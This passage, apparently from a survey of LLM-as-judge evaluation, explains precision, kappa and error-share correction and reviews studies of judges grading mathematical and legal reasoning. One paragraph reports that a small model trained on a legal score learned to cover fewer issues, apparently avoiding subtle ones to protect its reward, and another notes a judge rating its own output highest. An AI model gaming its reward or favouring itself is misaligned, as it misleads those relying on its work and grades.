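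If 5% of the steps are erroneous, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the counts are:

| | Erroneous | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the step | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Judge passes the step | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is 40 ÷ 135, or about 30%. Someone who reads only the flagged steps will find more than two false alarms for every real error. This is because sound steps far outnumber errors, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than catching 80% of the errors. Catching all 50 errors would raise precision only to 34%, but raising specificity to 0.98 while keeping sensitivity at 0.80 would raise it to 68%.

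The judge and the people agree on 895 of the 1,000 steps, or 89.5%, but a judge that passed every step would agree with the people on 95%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side uses each label. The people call 5% of steps erroneous and the judge flags 13.5%, so they would both flag a step by chance 0.7% of the time (0.05 × 0.135) and both pass it 82.2% of the time (0.95 × 0.865). Chance agreement is therefore 82.9%, and kappa is 0.39. The judge that passes every step gets a kappa of 0.

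Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If half the steps were erroneous, the same judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a kappa of 0.70. Two judges' kappas are therefore not comparable if one study used mostly sound traces and the other used mostly faulty ones. A judge's sensitivity and specificity, along with the share of errors in the material, are more useful to know.

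*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a real case of misleading agreement. Judges were asked whether answers to 500 school arithmetic problems were right, first without the reasoning behind the answers and then with it. About 94% of the answers were right. When a small judge, Qwen3-8B, saw the reasoning, its agreement with the truth rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it then accepted 99% of all answers, including 26 of the 30 wrong ones, so its sensitivity to wrong answers fell from 60% to 13%. Even kappa rose slightly, from 0.14 to 0.22, because the judge rejected far fewer right answers.

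### Consistency over repeated runs

If the judge in the 1,000-step example flagged exactly the same 135 steps in a second run, it would be perfectly consistent, but its precision would still be 30%.

In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) test whether the order of two answers affects judges' choices. They show each pair in both orders and give credit only if the judge picks the better answer both times, so a judge that is consistently wrong gets none. On a hard set of 245 pairs, the best and worst of seven judges scored 71.2 points apart. The gap is probably larger than it would be in ordinary use, because the set contains only pairs that at least one of the seven had judged wrongly.

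Another useful test is to reword the judge's instructions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changed test questions without altering their meaning, for example by adding typos or extra spaces. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. These models were answering questions, not grading, but a language model acting as a judge may be just as sensitive to wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so they could not fully separate the effect of the wording from ordinary randomness. Doing so for a judge requires several runs with each wording.

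### Replaced steps in sound solutions

Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C2-Faith*, planted errors in 450 mathematical solutions from PRM800K. Each solution had at least five steps, all of which human labellers had marked positive. A language model rewrote one step from the middle of each solution so that it no longer followed from the steps before it, and left the other steps unchanged. One rewrite changed "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but does not follow from the earlier steps.

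Mittal and Arike then gave three judges, all from 2025, two tasks. In the first, the judge received the steps up to and including the rewritten one and had to determine whether that last step followed. In the second, it received the whole solution and had to identify which step, if any, was inconsistent. They repeated both tasks with the original solutions to count false alarms.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
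|---|---|---|---|
| One step: rewritten steps flagged | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step: original steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Precision if 5% of steps were erroneous | 28% | 14% | 32% |
| Whole solution: faulty solutions flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution: correct step identified | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution: sound solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

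The precision row is calculated from the two rows above it. DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most rewritten steps, but if 5% of steps were wrong, about six in seven of its flags would be false alarms. GPT-4.1's results are close to those of the judge in the earlier example.

False-alarm rates are much higher for whole solutions than for single steps because a solution with 13 steps (the median here) gives a judge 13 chances to raise a false alarm. If o4-mini had an independent 10.4% chance of flagging each sound step, it would flag at least one step in about 76% of sound solutions of that length. It flagged only 40.4% of sound solutions, so seeing the whole solution may make it less likely to flag each step. Some of the false alarms may be real flaws that the PRM800K labellers missed.

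When the judges chose the wrong step, they tended to choose one too early. Mittal and Arike suggest that a judge stops at the first suspicious step without checking the rest. Still, among the faulty solutions that each judge flagged, 76% to 81% of its choices were within two steps of the rewritten step. A judge's flags are therefore more useful for finding the passage to reread than for identifying the exact faulty step.

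The errors that o4-mini missed were mostly in words. Mathematical symbols made up 23.5% of the text in the rewritten steps that it caught and 13.9% in those it missed. It caught 93.1% of the changes to a number but 81.1% of the moderate rewordings, of which there were only 37. This is discouraging for law, where most steps contain no symbols. A judge that does well in mathematics still needs to be compared with lawyers before it grades legal reasoning.

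All three judges caught 79.8% of the rewritten steps, and Mittal and Arike estimate that combining the judges could raise detection above 98%. But if a flag from any one judge were enough, the combination would also wrongly flag at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone wrongly flags that many. A majority vote would avoid many of those false alarms but would miss errors that only one judge flags.

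### Missing steps

*C2-Faith* also tests whether judges notice omissions. Mittal and Arike removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked the judges to rate its completeness from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 supplied the reference ratings, with the advantage of seeing the full solution and a list of the missing steps.

| Average rating | 10% removed | 30% removed | 50% removed | 70% removed |
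|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.47 | 3.06 | 2.44 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 3.74 | 3.39 | 2.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 3.29 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 3.63 | 3.26 | 2.91 |

All three judges were too generous at every level. They also ranked the solutions poorly. The rank correlation between a judge's ratings and the reference ratings never exceeded 0.33, and for DeepSeek-V3.1 it was about zero when 10% of the steps were missing.

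The reference ratings come from GPT-4.1 rather than people, and it may rate differently just because it has seen the list of missing steps. Some of those steps may also have been easy for a reader to fill in. But the judges gave solutions with 70% of their middle steps removed an average of about 3 out of 4, which suggests that they often rate text that reads smoothly as if it were complete.

Li and colleagues found a similar weakness when judges compare two answers. GPT-4o wrote flawed versions of correct answers to questions in law, medicine, science and other fields. Each version contained an invented fact, a reversed inference, an overstated claim or an omission. On the hard set of 245 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, 89.7%, but it was right on only 59.2% of the pairs with an omission. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 80.5% overall but did 11.3 points better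 than Sonnet on omissions.

Because the judges' mistakes had determined which pairs were in that set, Li and colleagues built another 139 hard pairs without using the judges' results. On these new pairs, the two judges best at spotting omissions were among the three worst overall. A single accuracy figure could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong judge for legal work, where an argument may fail because it omits an exception.

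### ProcessBench and PRMBench

ProcessBench tests judges on errors that models made themselves. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) note in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* that the benchmark's solutions come from 12 models, all released in 2024. Newer models may make different and less obvious mistakes, so a high score on ProcessBench doesn't guarantee that a judge can grade their traces. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, discarded solutions their experts could not agree on, which probably removed many of the hardest cases.

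ProcessBench scores such as StepWiser's 64.1 are harmonic means of two accuracies, so judges that behave very differently can get the same score. One judge might find the first error in 64% of faulty solutions and accept 64% of error-free ones, while another finds the first error in 50% and accepts 89%. Both score 64, but the second raises far fewer false alarms, so it is better for a collection of mostly error-free traces.

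Applying the same formula to the whole-solution results from *C2-Faith* gives 63.5 for o4-mini, 53.1 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 50.6 for GPT-4.1. A judge with a detection rate of around 90% can therefore score much lower once it also has to find the right step and avoid flagging sound solutions. These figures don't show whether o4-mini is as good as StepWiser, because the two were tested on different solutions and the *C2-Faith* errors are planted.

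PRMBench also contains planted errors, and the people tested on it scored in the eighties. Mittal and Arike point out that both benchmarks were built mainly to test process reward models and critic models (models that write critiques of solutions), and that neither measures how complete a solution is. PRMBench does include missing premises among its errors, but it does not require a judge to report how much of the argument is missing.

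### Right answers that hide bad reasoning

A judge that can solve a problem may check the answer and neglect the reasoning. To test this, Sun and colleagues made 1,001 flawed solutions to mathematics problems, all of which still end in the answer that the original solution gave. They introduced the flaws in four ways:

- removing a premise from the question, so that the solution relies on information the question no longer contains
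- shuffling the steps
- deleting an essential step
- having a model rewrite the solution as circular reasoning.

Nine models graded these solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant flawless. A grade below 3 counted as spotting the flaw. The instructions included two graded examples, one with shuffled steps and one with an invented premise. The same models solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers.

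All nine models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They gave full marks to at least 90.5% of the sound solutions and spotted at least 97.4% of the flawed ones with wrong answers. But o1 spotted only 25.2% of the flawed solutions with right answers, and GPT-5 spotted 51.6%. Newer models generally did better. The best, Claude Fable 5, spotted 83.4% and gave the rest full marks.

Sun and colleagues also recruited 195 people in the United States, who solved 80.8% of the problems they attempted and spotted the flaw in 74.5% of the solutions with flawed reasoning but a right answer. The gap between these two rates was much smaller than it was for most of the models. However, the percentages are not directly comparable, because the people had only school arithmetic problems, while about half of the models' items were harder competition problems, on which the models did worse.

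The clearest evidence that the final answer affects how models grade reasoning comes from an experiment on four open models. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that each model had accepted and added 1 to the correct final answer, without changing the reasoning. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. This shows that the correct answer had helped the flawed reasoning pass, though the models may have noticed only the new mistake at the end and not the original flaw. Hiding the answer from a judge might therefore help, but probably not completely, because the last steps of a trace often reveal it and a strong judge can work it out alone.

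Some of the judges' apparent failures are debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and Sun and colleagues object that the model credited the solution with an equation it doesn't contain. But the solution does include the true statement that 20 is the only whole number that makes 60 when combined with its double. That is enough to justify the answer, so a lenient teacher might also give it full marks.

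All nine models did poorly on missing steps, but the people were also close to chance. There is no consensus on how much a solution may leave out, so some of these results may reflect a different standard of completeness.

Process reward models had similar trouble with the flawed solutions, although their training is meant to make them check each step. Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, so the size of the effect in law is unknown. The same problem could arise with the hearsay question, since a judge that would itself correctly answer "not hearsay" may grade S4 too generously.

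### Judges that reasoning persuades

Tu and colleagues found that reasoning can also make a judge accept wrong answers. Qwen3-8B correctly answered only 23.2% of the 500 factual questions they took from Natural Questions. When Qwen3-8B then judged the answers without seeing the reasoning, it accepted 57.8% of the answers. When it also saw the reasoning, it accepted 88.0%. For 34.0% of all the questions, the reasoning made it accept a wrong answer that it had rejected without the reasoning.

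Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. It accepted 43.0% of the answers when it did not see the reasoning and 18.8% when it did, and its agreement with the truth rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. It seems to have used errors in the reasoning as evidence against the answer. But it also became too strict, wrongly rejecting a right answer on 10.2% of all questions, up from 2.2%. With the reasoning, it rejected more than two-fifths of the right answers.

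When the answers and reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning looks plausible even when it is wrong. If so, judges may miss more errors in the reasoning of models that write well, and comparisons will favour those models.

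To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four statements that had nothing to do with the question. One was that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They then made some or all of the statements false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. In this test, 44.8% of the answers were right. The table gives the share that each judge accepted:

| Reasoning shown to the judge | Qwen3-8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
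|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.0% | 48.6% | 24.4% |
| Four true statements at the start | 61.0% | 18.4% | 1.0% |
| Four true statements at the end | 86.0% | 39.2% | 1.8% |
| Four false statements at the start | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Four false statements at the end | 76.2% | 36.2% | 10.0% |

The insertions didn't change the answers, so an ideal judge's verdicts would have stayed the same. But irrelevant text changed the verdicts a lot, even when it was true. DeepSeek-V3.1 rejected almost every answer, including nearly all the correct ones. Making the statements false had a much less consistent effect, and GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers when the four opening statements were false than when they were true. Insertions at the start affected Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o more than insertions at the end.

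These judges graded answers rather than steps, and they had to give a verdict without reasoning first, which may have made them rely more on general impressions. Still, a similar effect could distort step labels. A judge that reads S3, the irrelevant advice about brakes, might then distrust S4, S5 and S6, though only S4 deserves it. A grader can check for this by deleting S3 and seeing whether the other steps' labels change.

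### Separate ratings that measure the same thing

Some judges rate several qualities at once, but the separate ratings may add little information. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for multiple-choice questions. The judge gave scores from 0 to 100 for logical coherence, completeness of steps, clarity, justification of the answer and overall quality. Every pair of scores correlated at 0.9 or more, so the researchers used only the overall score.

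The correlations have two possible explanations. The qualities may really occur together, since a model that understands a question is likely to write reasoning that is both coherent and complete, or the judge may form one general impression and repeat it five times. The correlations alone can't show which is right, but planting a fault could. Removing S5 from the hearsay trace, for example, would leave it just as clear but less complete, so a judge that rates each quality separately should lower only some of its ratings. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that made targeted changes like this and found that language models confuse different criteria.

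In the same study, correct answers tended to have higher reasoning scores, which Romanou and colleagues take as a sign that the scores are meaningful. But their prompt gave the judge the correct answer. Although they removed the final answer from each trace and told the judge to ignore whether the model was right, the judge could often infer the model's answer from the reasoning. Part of the link between reasoning scores and accuracy may therefore come from the judge's knowledge of the correct answer.

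### Why some studies find high agreement

In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, a study of how models respond to mathematics problems that have no solution, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) report almost perfect agreement between a judge and people. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, classified each trace by whether the model had tried to solve the problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable. Two of the researchers labelled 100 of the traces by hand. The judge's kappa with each of them was 0.94, and their kappa with each other was 0.96.

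The task was much easier than grading steps. The judge gave each whole trace one of two labels, so it didn't have to locate anything within the trace. When a model gives up on a problem, this is usually explicit in the text. The prompt also told the judge not to assess whether the reasoning was correct or whether the problem really had a solution, so it needed to understand the text but not check the mathematics.

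Agreement was lower when a judge had to interpret reasoning more closely. Sun and colleagues used Claude Haiku 5.5 to classify how models graded, including whether they had missed a flaw or noticed something odd and invented an excuse for it. People who checked 100 cases agreed with its labels 74% of the time.

Other good results come from tasks where the judge had help. Kim and colleagues' chess judges had a summary from Stockfish. Sun and colleagues' models spotted nearly all the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but a model could tell that something had gone wrong in these by solving the problem itself. Step grading is hardest when the judge has no reference solution and must find an error expressed in ordinary words in a long trace that reaches the right answer. High agreement on an easier task is weak evidence of how well a judge will do on this one, and even weaker evidence of whether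 it can tell which steps change the answer.

### Correcting a measured error share

A judge with known weaknesses can still give a good estimate of how common errors are. If p is the true share of erroneous steps, the judge flags two groups of steps, the errors it catches and the sound steps it wrongly suspects:

- observed share = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

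- p = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 17% of the steps in a large collection of traces. The corrected share of erroneous steps is (0.17 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.65, or about 18.5%. Out of 1,000 steps, about 185 are erroneous. The judge catches about 129 of them, misses about 55, and wrongly flags about 41 sound steps. The misses and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the flagged share is close to the corrected share even though about a quarter of the flags are wrong. In the first example, where the judge flagged 13.5% of the steps, the formula lowers the share to the true 5%.

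The correction can't show which steps are erroneous. It also relies on several assumptions.

The judge must be as accurate on the new material as it was in the test. This is often doubtful if the test used planted errors, or if it used mathematics and the new material is law. Accuracy can also vary within one collection. Sun and colleagues' models were far better at spotting flawed reasoning when the answer was wrong. If a collection contains mostly right answers and the judge's real sensitivity there is 0.50, an observed share of 17% flawed traces implies a true share of 26.7%, not 18.5%. Measuring sensitivity and specificity separately for traces with right and wrong answers, and for each model being compared, is safer.

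The estimates of sensitivity and specificity must also be precise. If people label 100 sound steps and the judge passes 95 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be from about 0.89 to 0.98. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the corrected share could then be from 10% to 22%. The uncertainty is larger if many of the 100 steps come from the same few traces, because a judge that misinterprets a trace may mislabel several of its steps.

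The formula is unreliable for very weak judges. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge flags sound and erroneous steps equally often, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is just above 1, small errors in the inputs cause very large errors in the result. The result can also be negative. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag at least 5% of steps. If it flags only 4%, the result is negative, either by chance or because the specificity is wrong for this material.

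The calculation assumes the human labels are right. If people would disagree about many of the steps, the corrected figure estimates how often these particular labelers would have found an error.

For token shares, the grader also has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity in tokens, because a judge may miss long errors more often than short ones. With all three labels, the grader instead needs to know how often the judge gives each label to steps that are really correct, erroneous or irrelevant, and then has to solve three equations together.

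A simpler method, for anyone who can pay people to label part of the new collection, is to check a random sample of the flagged steps and another of the steps that passed. If 76% of the flagged steps and 6.7% of the others are erroneous, the true share of erroneous steps is 0.17 × 76% + 0.83 × 6.7%, which is again about 18.5%. This method doesn't assume that the judge performs as it did on an earlier test. But it needs a large sample of the steps that passed, because errors are rare among them and each one found represents many in the unchecked steps.

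## Grading legal reasoning and what it finds

Most tests of language-model judges so far used mathematics problems, which have one right answer. A legal question may have no agreed answer, and lawyers care about an argument's omissions as much as its errors. Several research teams have built grading methods for law that account for these differences.

### What makes legal steps hard to label

Lawyers often set out an argument in four parts: issue, rule, application and conclusion (IRAC). In the hearsay trace, the issue is whether Dan's words are hearsay, S1 states the rule, S2 and S5 apply it to the facts, and S6 is the conclusion. A grader can usually check the rule against a source, but the application is harder to check because the parties often dispute it.

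*CourtReasoner* (Han, Takashima et al., 2025) points out that experts often disagree about cases that reach litigation or appeal, and that US Supreme Court justices frequently split. If a grader has only the majority's opinion as a reference, a dissenting judge's reasoning will look erroneous. Some rules also contain words such as "reasonable" or "substantial", which require a value judgement as well as deduction.

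Relevance depends on which rule governs the case. S3, the advice about checking brakes, is irrelevant to hearsay but would be relevant if the question were whether Dan drove negligently. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o3 analysed whether a judgment was enforceable, but the parties had agreed to that judgment, and the appeal court could not review it. The analysis had no bearing on the appeal, however good it was. Han and colleagues class this as a factual error, but under the definitions used here it is closer to a long irrelevant step.

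Lawyers also expect a statement of law to cite an authority. In another example, a model wrote that gross negligence and wilful or wanton misconduct mean the same thing in South Dakota. This is correct, but the model cited no case, and Han and colleagues count the omission as a significant legal error. Under the four questions used here, the sentence would pass as a bare statement of a rule.

Omissions can be as serious as errors. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* describes a Korean case in which the beneficiary of an insurance policy sues the insurer after a death. The insurer has to pay only if the death resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Even if a trace predicted the right outcome and contained only true statements, a lawyer could not rely on it if it left out whether the cause was external.

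### Splitting a contract answer into data points

Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) began their work on *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* by asking four lawyers how they review another lawyer's work. The lawyers typically split the text into assertions, check each one against the contract, decide whether the true ones are relevant, and then look for important omissions.

LeMAJ has a language model do the same with answers to questions about contracts. In a single prompt, the judge receives the contract, the question and the answer. It splits the answer into "legal data points", which are self-contained pieces of information, and gives each one a label:

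- incorrect, if it contains a factual error or an invention
- irrelevant, if it is true but does not help to answer the question
- correct, if it is both true and relevant.

The judge then adds a data point labelled "missing" for each critical piece of information that the answer lacks.

Unlike the four questions, LeMAJ checks truth before relevance, so a false statement on an unrelated subject is "incorrect".

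Four scores follow from the labels:

- correctness = correct ÷ (correct + incorrect)
- precision = correct ÷ (correct + irrelevant)
- recall = correct ÷ (correct + missing)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Enguehard and colleagues use F1 as the overall score for relevance. In one example, the question is about the payment terms of a service contract. The answer has two correct points: the terms depend on a separate statement of services, and the customer must pay invoices within 45 days. A third point, that an order form may set different terms, is labelled irrelevant. The answer does not mention that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer does not pay. Correctness is therefore 100%, while precision, recall and F1 are all 67%.

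The "irrelevant" label is debatable here, because a customer whose order form requires payment within 30 days would want to know that the form overrides the contract.

Readers need to consider the two main scores together because incorrect points do not affect F1. An answer with one correct point and nine false ones would have an F1 of 1 if it omitted nothing. The formulas also give every point the same weight, though Enguehard and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights when omissions matter most.

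### Checking for the issues a court decided

A LeMAJ judge must identify what is missing without a list of what should be there. LEGIT, the data set behind *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, provides such a list. The data set contains 24,406 judgments by Korean district courts in civil and administrative cases, 300 of them for testing. It excludes cases whose outcome depends on the court's discretion, such as claims for damages.

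For each case, Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the facts and arranged the issues in a tree. The top of the tree is what the plaintiff wants the court to order. Each issue below it consists of one party's argument and the court's conclusion about it, and an issue can divide into smaller ones. In the insurance case, the top is the demand for payment, the next level is whether the death was an insured accident, and the level below that contains the three conditions. The median case has seven issues. The researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand.

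A model being tested sees the facts and the plaintiff's demand but not the tree. It writes an analysis and predicts the court's order. For each issue, a judge then decides whether the analysis covers it and, if so, whether it reaches the court's conclusion. The maximum score is 10. If N is the number of issues below the top of the tree:

- score = 5 (if the order is right) + 2 × issues covered ÷ N + 3 × issues covered with the right conclusion ÷ N

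An analysis that covers three of four issues, gets two of those three right and predicts the right order scores 5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 8.

This scoring can reveal differences in reasoning that checking only the outcome would miss. In one case, a company in debt had paid off one creditor at the expense of the others. Another creditor can ask a Korean court to undo such a payment if three conditions are met. Although both models predicted the wrong court order, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified all three conditions, while EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model, identified one.

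However, half the points depend on predicting the order correctly. A lucky guess with no analysis scores 5, and so does a response that gets every issue right but predicts the wrong order. The grading doesn't deduct points for irrelevant text or for false statements about something outside the tree. It also gives no credit for a good argument that neither party raised.

The score also leaves out citations, because a grader that compared a model's citations with the judgment's would mark many valid ones as wrong. The researchers found at least 25 Supreme Court cases in the data that stand for the same point of law, and each judgment cites only one or two of them. The same problem applies to any attempt to grade law against a reference.

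When the researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, using the score as a reward, it reached the right conclusion more often but covered fewer issues. The researchers suspect that it learned to avoid subtle issues, where a mistake could make the larger conclusion wrong. Giving the model relevant statutes and cases improved both coverage and correctness.

### Matching an expert template

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) focuses on insider trading cases, in which someone trades shares using information that is not yet public. Its data set, MSLR, contains 1,389 Chinese legal documents issued between 2005 and 2024.

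A professor and two doctoral students designed an IRAC-based template for the reasoning in these cases. It follows a case from the formation of the inside information to who knew of it, what they traded, how much they gained, which law applies and what the penalty is. The decisions have an average of 43 completed fields each and 59,771 in total. For more than 900 cases, two people filled in the template separately and a third settled their differences. For the rest, DeepSeek-V3 filled it in and a legal expert reviewed every item.

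The 59,771 labels record what the official decisions contain, not whether each step is correct. They serve as a checklist for grading a model's analysis of the same cases. For each case, the grader divides the number of reference fields that the model matched by the total number of reference fields. IRAC Recall is the average of this fraction over all cases.

Dates and amounts must match exactly. For descriptions, a program converts both versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and counts them as a match if their similarity is at least 0.6. This could let serious mistakes through, because "he knew about the merger" and "he did not know about the merger" are similar in most respects. IRAC Recall also doesn't penalize errors or padding outside the template.

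The second score comes from DeepSeek-R1, which gives each analysis an A, B or C for its logic, completeness and use of the law. An A counts as 1, a B as 0.5 and a C as 0. The two scores can give very different impressions of the same model:

| Model | IRAC Recall | DeepSeek-R1's score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 72.5% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8% | 94.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7% | 93.7% |

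Yu and colleagues conclude that some models write analyses that seem coherent but do not follow the reasoning of a real decision. That may be right, but DeepSeek-R1 gave itself the highest score of all 19 models, so its scores may favor its own way of reasoning, or that of similar models such as QwQ-32B.

Telling the models to follow the experts' sequence of steps helped some but made others reason worse. The judge's score for GPT-4o rose to 89.0%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell to 62.7% and its IRAC Recall to 58.6%. Legal experts who read the weaker analyses found misapplied provisions and invented content.

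### Omissions and irrelevant points

Legal experts applied LeMAJ's labels to a set of answers about commercial contracts, and Enguehard and colleagues compared the experts' labels with those of two judges. The percentages below come from the combined labels for all the answers.

| | Legal experts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 901 | 791 | 1,229 |
| Incorrect | 24 | 41 | 0 |
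| Irrelevant | 362 | 347 | 177 |
| Missing | 857 | 785 | 445 |
| Correctness | 97.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Precision | 71.3% | 69.5% | 87.4% |
| Recall | 51.3% | 50.2% | 73.4% |

According to the experts, missing points outnumbered errors by about 36 to 1. Of the 1,287 points that the answers contained, 70% were correct, 28% irrelevant and 2% incorrect. The answers lacked almost half of what the experts wanted, but they would look excellent if judged only by their share of errors. The exact share missing depends on how much detail the experts expect.

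The table also shows that a weak judge makes the same answers look much better. Haiku, the smaller model, found no errors and only about half as many omissions as the experts did.

LEGIT's results also suggest that models omit some issues and make mistakes about the ones they cover. The best of twelve models, GPT-4.1, scored 5.71 out of 10. In the insurance case, o3 wrongly concluded that the man had choked to death, apparently misled by a paramedic's report. A small EXAONE model never listed the three conditions of an insured accident, and its analysis turned to irrelevant matters.

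When a model missed all the smaller issues under a larger one, or got some of them wrong, it was much less likely to be right about the larger issue. The researchers suggest that better reasoning causes better predictions, but difficult cases could produce the same pattern.

### Misreadings of the law and facts

Mishra and colleagues developed their list of errors by reading models' answers to questions on US civil procedure. They distinguish three kinds of error in the steps before the conclusion:

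- A misinterpretation misunderstands or misapplies the law, the facts or the question, or leaves out part of them.
- An irrelevant premise does not help to solve the question, and may divert the reasoning from it.
- A factual hallucination contradicts the facts of the case or has no basis in them.

A separate set of labels records whether the final answer is right and whether the premises behind it are false or incomplete.

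The human annotators read 120 traces from four models, with about 537 steps in total. Roughly three-quarters of the steps were free of errors. The annotators found 115 misinterpretations, 8 irrelevant premises and 8 factual hallucinations. The misinterpretations include some omissions, because the definition covers both. Each question came with the relevant law, which probably kept the number of hallucinations low, since a model that has to recall the law from memory has more opportunity to make it up.

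Two scores summarize the labels:

- soundness = error-free premises ÷ all premises
- correctness = 1 if every premise and the conclusion are right, and 0 otherwise

In the hearsay trace, S1 to S5 are the premises and S6 is the conclusion. Three of the five premises have no errors, so soundness is 60%. Correctness is 0, and it would still be 0 without S4, because the harmless advice about brakes counts as an error.

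The automatic grader marked only 44.5% of GPT-4o's traces correct throughout, but their average soundness was 78.4%. Soundness can look high because much of a trace repeats the facts and rules the model was given. Mishra and colleagues observe that most errors occur in the smaller part where the model draws new inferences. A score based on the share of correct tokens would have the same weakness.

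Mishra and colleagues' annotators labeled about 1.5% of steps irrelevant, while in the other study 28% of the data points in the contract answers got that label. The tasks and models were different, and the standard for irrelevance probably was too. A lawyer who wants a short answer to a question about a contract may object to background that would be acceptable in an exam answer.

### Invalid arguments and irrelevant citations

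Han and colleagues set a harder task, based on 50 US court opinions. They gave AI systems that can search for sources a legal issue, the background and facts of the case, and a side to argue for. The systems had to write the whole reasoning section of a court's opinion. Lawyers and paralegals then graded each analysis in three stages:

1. Is each cited case relevant?
2. Does the analysis correctly identify the conditions that the cited law sets?
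3. Does the argument show that the facts meet those conditions?

If a citation failed the first stage, the graders skipped its other two stages. They also stopped after the second stage for any condition the analysis got wrong. This kept them from grading an argument that rested on the wrong law. They scored each of the three qualities from 0 to 4.

More than 60% of the outputs contained invalid arguments, and more than 53% contained irrelevant citations. These are percentages of whole outputs, which averaged about 1,060 to 5,020 words depending on the system, so most of the individual arguments may still have been valid. GPT-4o with its Deep Research tool averaged 3.08 out of 4 for argument validity when it argued for the side that had won in court.

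Its average score fell to 2.25 when it argued for the losing side. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that models are worse at reasoning from the other side of a case. But the losing side may also have had the weaker case, and a lawyer's score on the same task would be a useful comparison.

They also deleted single facts from the cases and told the system to reach the same result without them. The validity score fell to 2.65 without the most important fact and to 2.69 without the least important one, so losing an important fact is unlikely to explain most of the drop. They also forbade the system to reuse the court's method, which may have made the task harder whichever fact was missing. There were only 15 cases for each deletion.

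The graders' written comments give a better idea of what was wrong. GPT-4o sorted them into types:

| Type of fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Factual error | 24% |
| Quotation without a citation | 24% |
| Circular reasoning | 20% |
| Unnecessary analysis | 12% |
| Misquotation | 8% |
| Insufficient analysis | 8% |
| Change of side | 8% |
| Wrong citation | 4% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, so some comments must have had more than one type. They are all multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of only 25. In one factual error, the system exaggerated an expert witness's testimony by adding the words "vast majority". An error like this is easy to miss without reading the original, because it changes the strength of an otherwise familiar claim.

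### Agreement between judges and lawyers

The five studies measure agreement differently, so the figures below are not directly comparable, but they still show where judges do well and where they do badly.

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
| LEGIT | Alpha of 0.87 | Alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 for GPT and Gemini models |
| Yu and colleagues | Alpha of 0.83 for filling in the template | Same grade for 88% of analyses |
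| Mishra and colleagues | Average kappa of 0.82 on 10 traces | 87% of errors caught, 89% of sound steps passed |
| Enguehard and colleagues | 0.88 for correctness, 0.54 for relevance | Correlation of 0.26 and 0.70 for correctness, 0.37 and 0.35 for relevance |
| Han and colleagues | 67% to 92%, depending on the task | Correlation of 0 to 0.29 for argument validity when GPT-4o argued the winning side |

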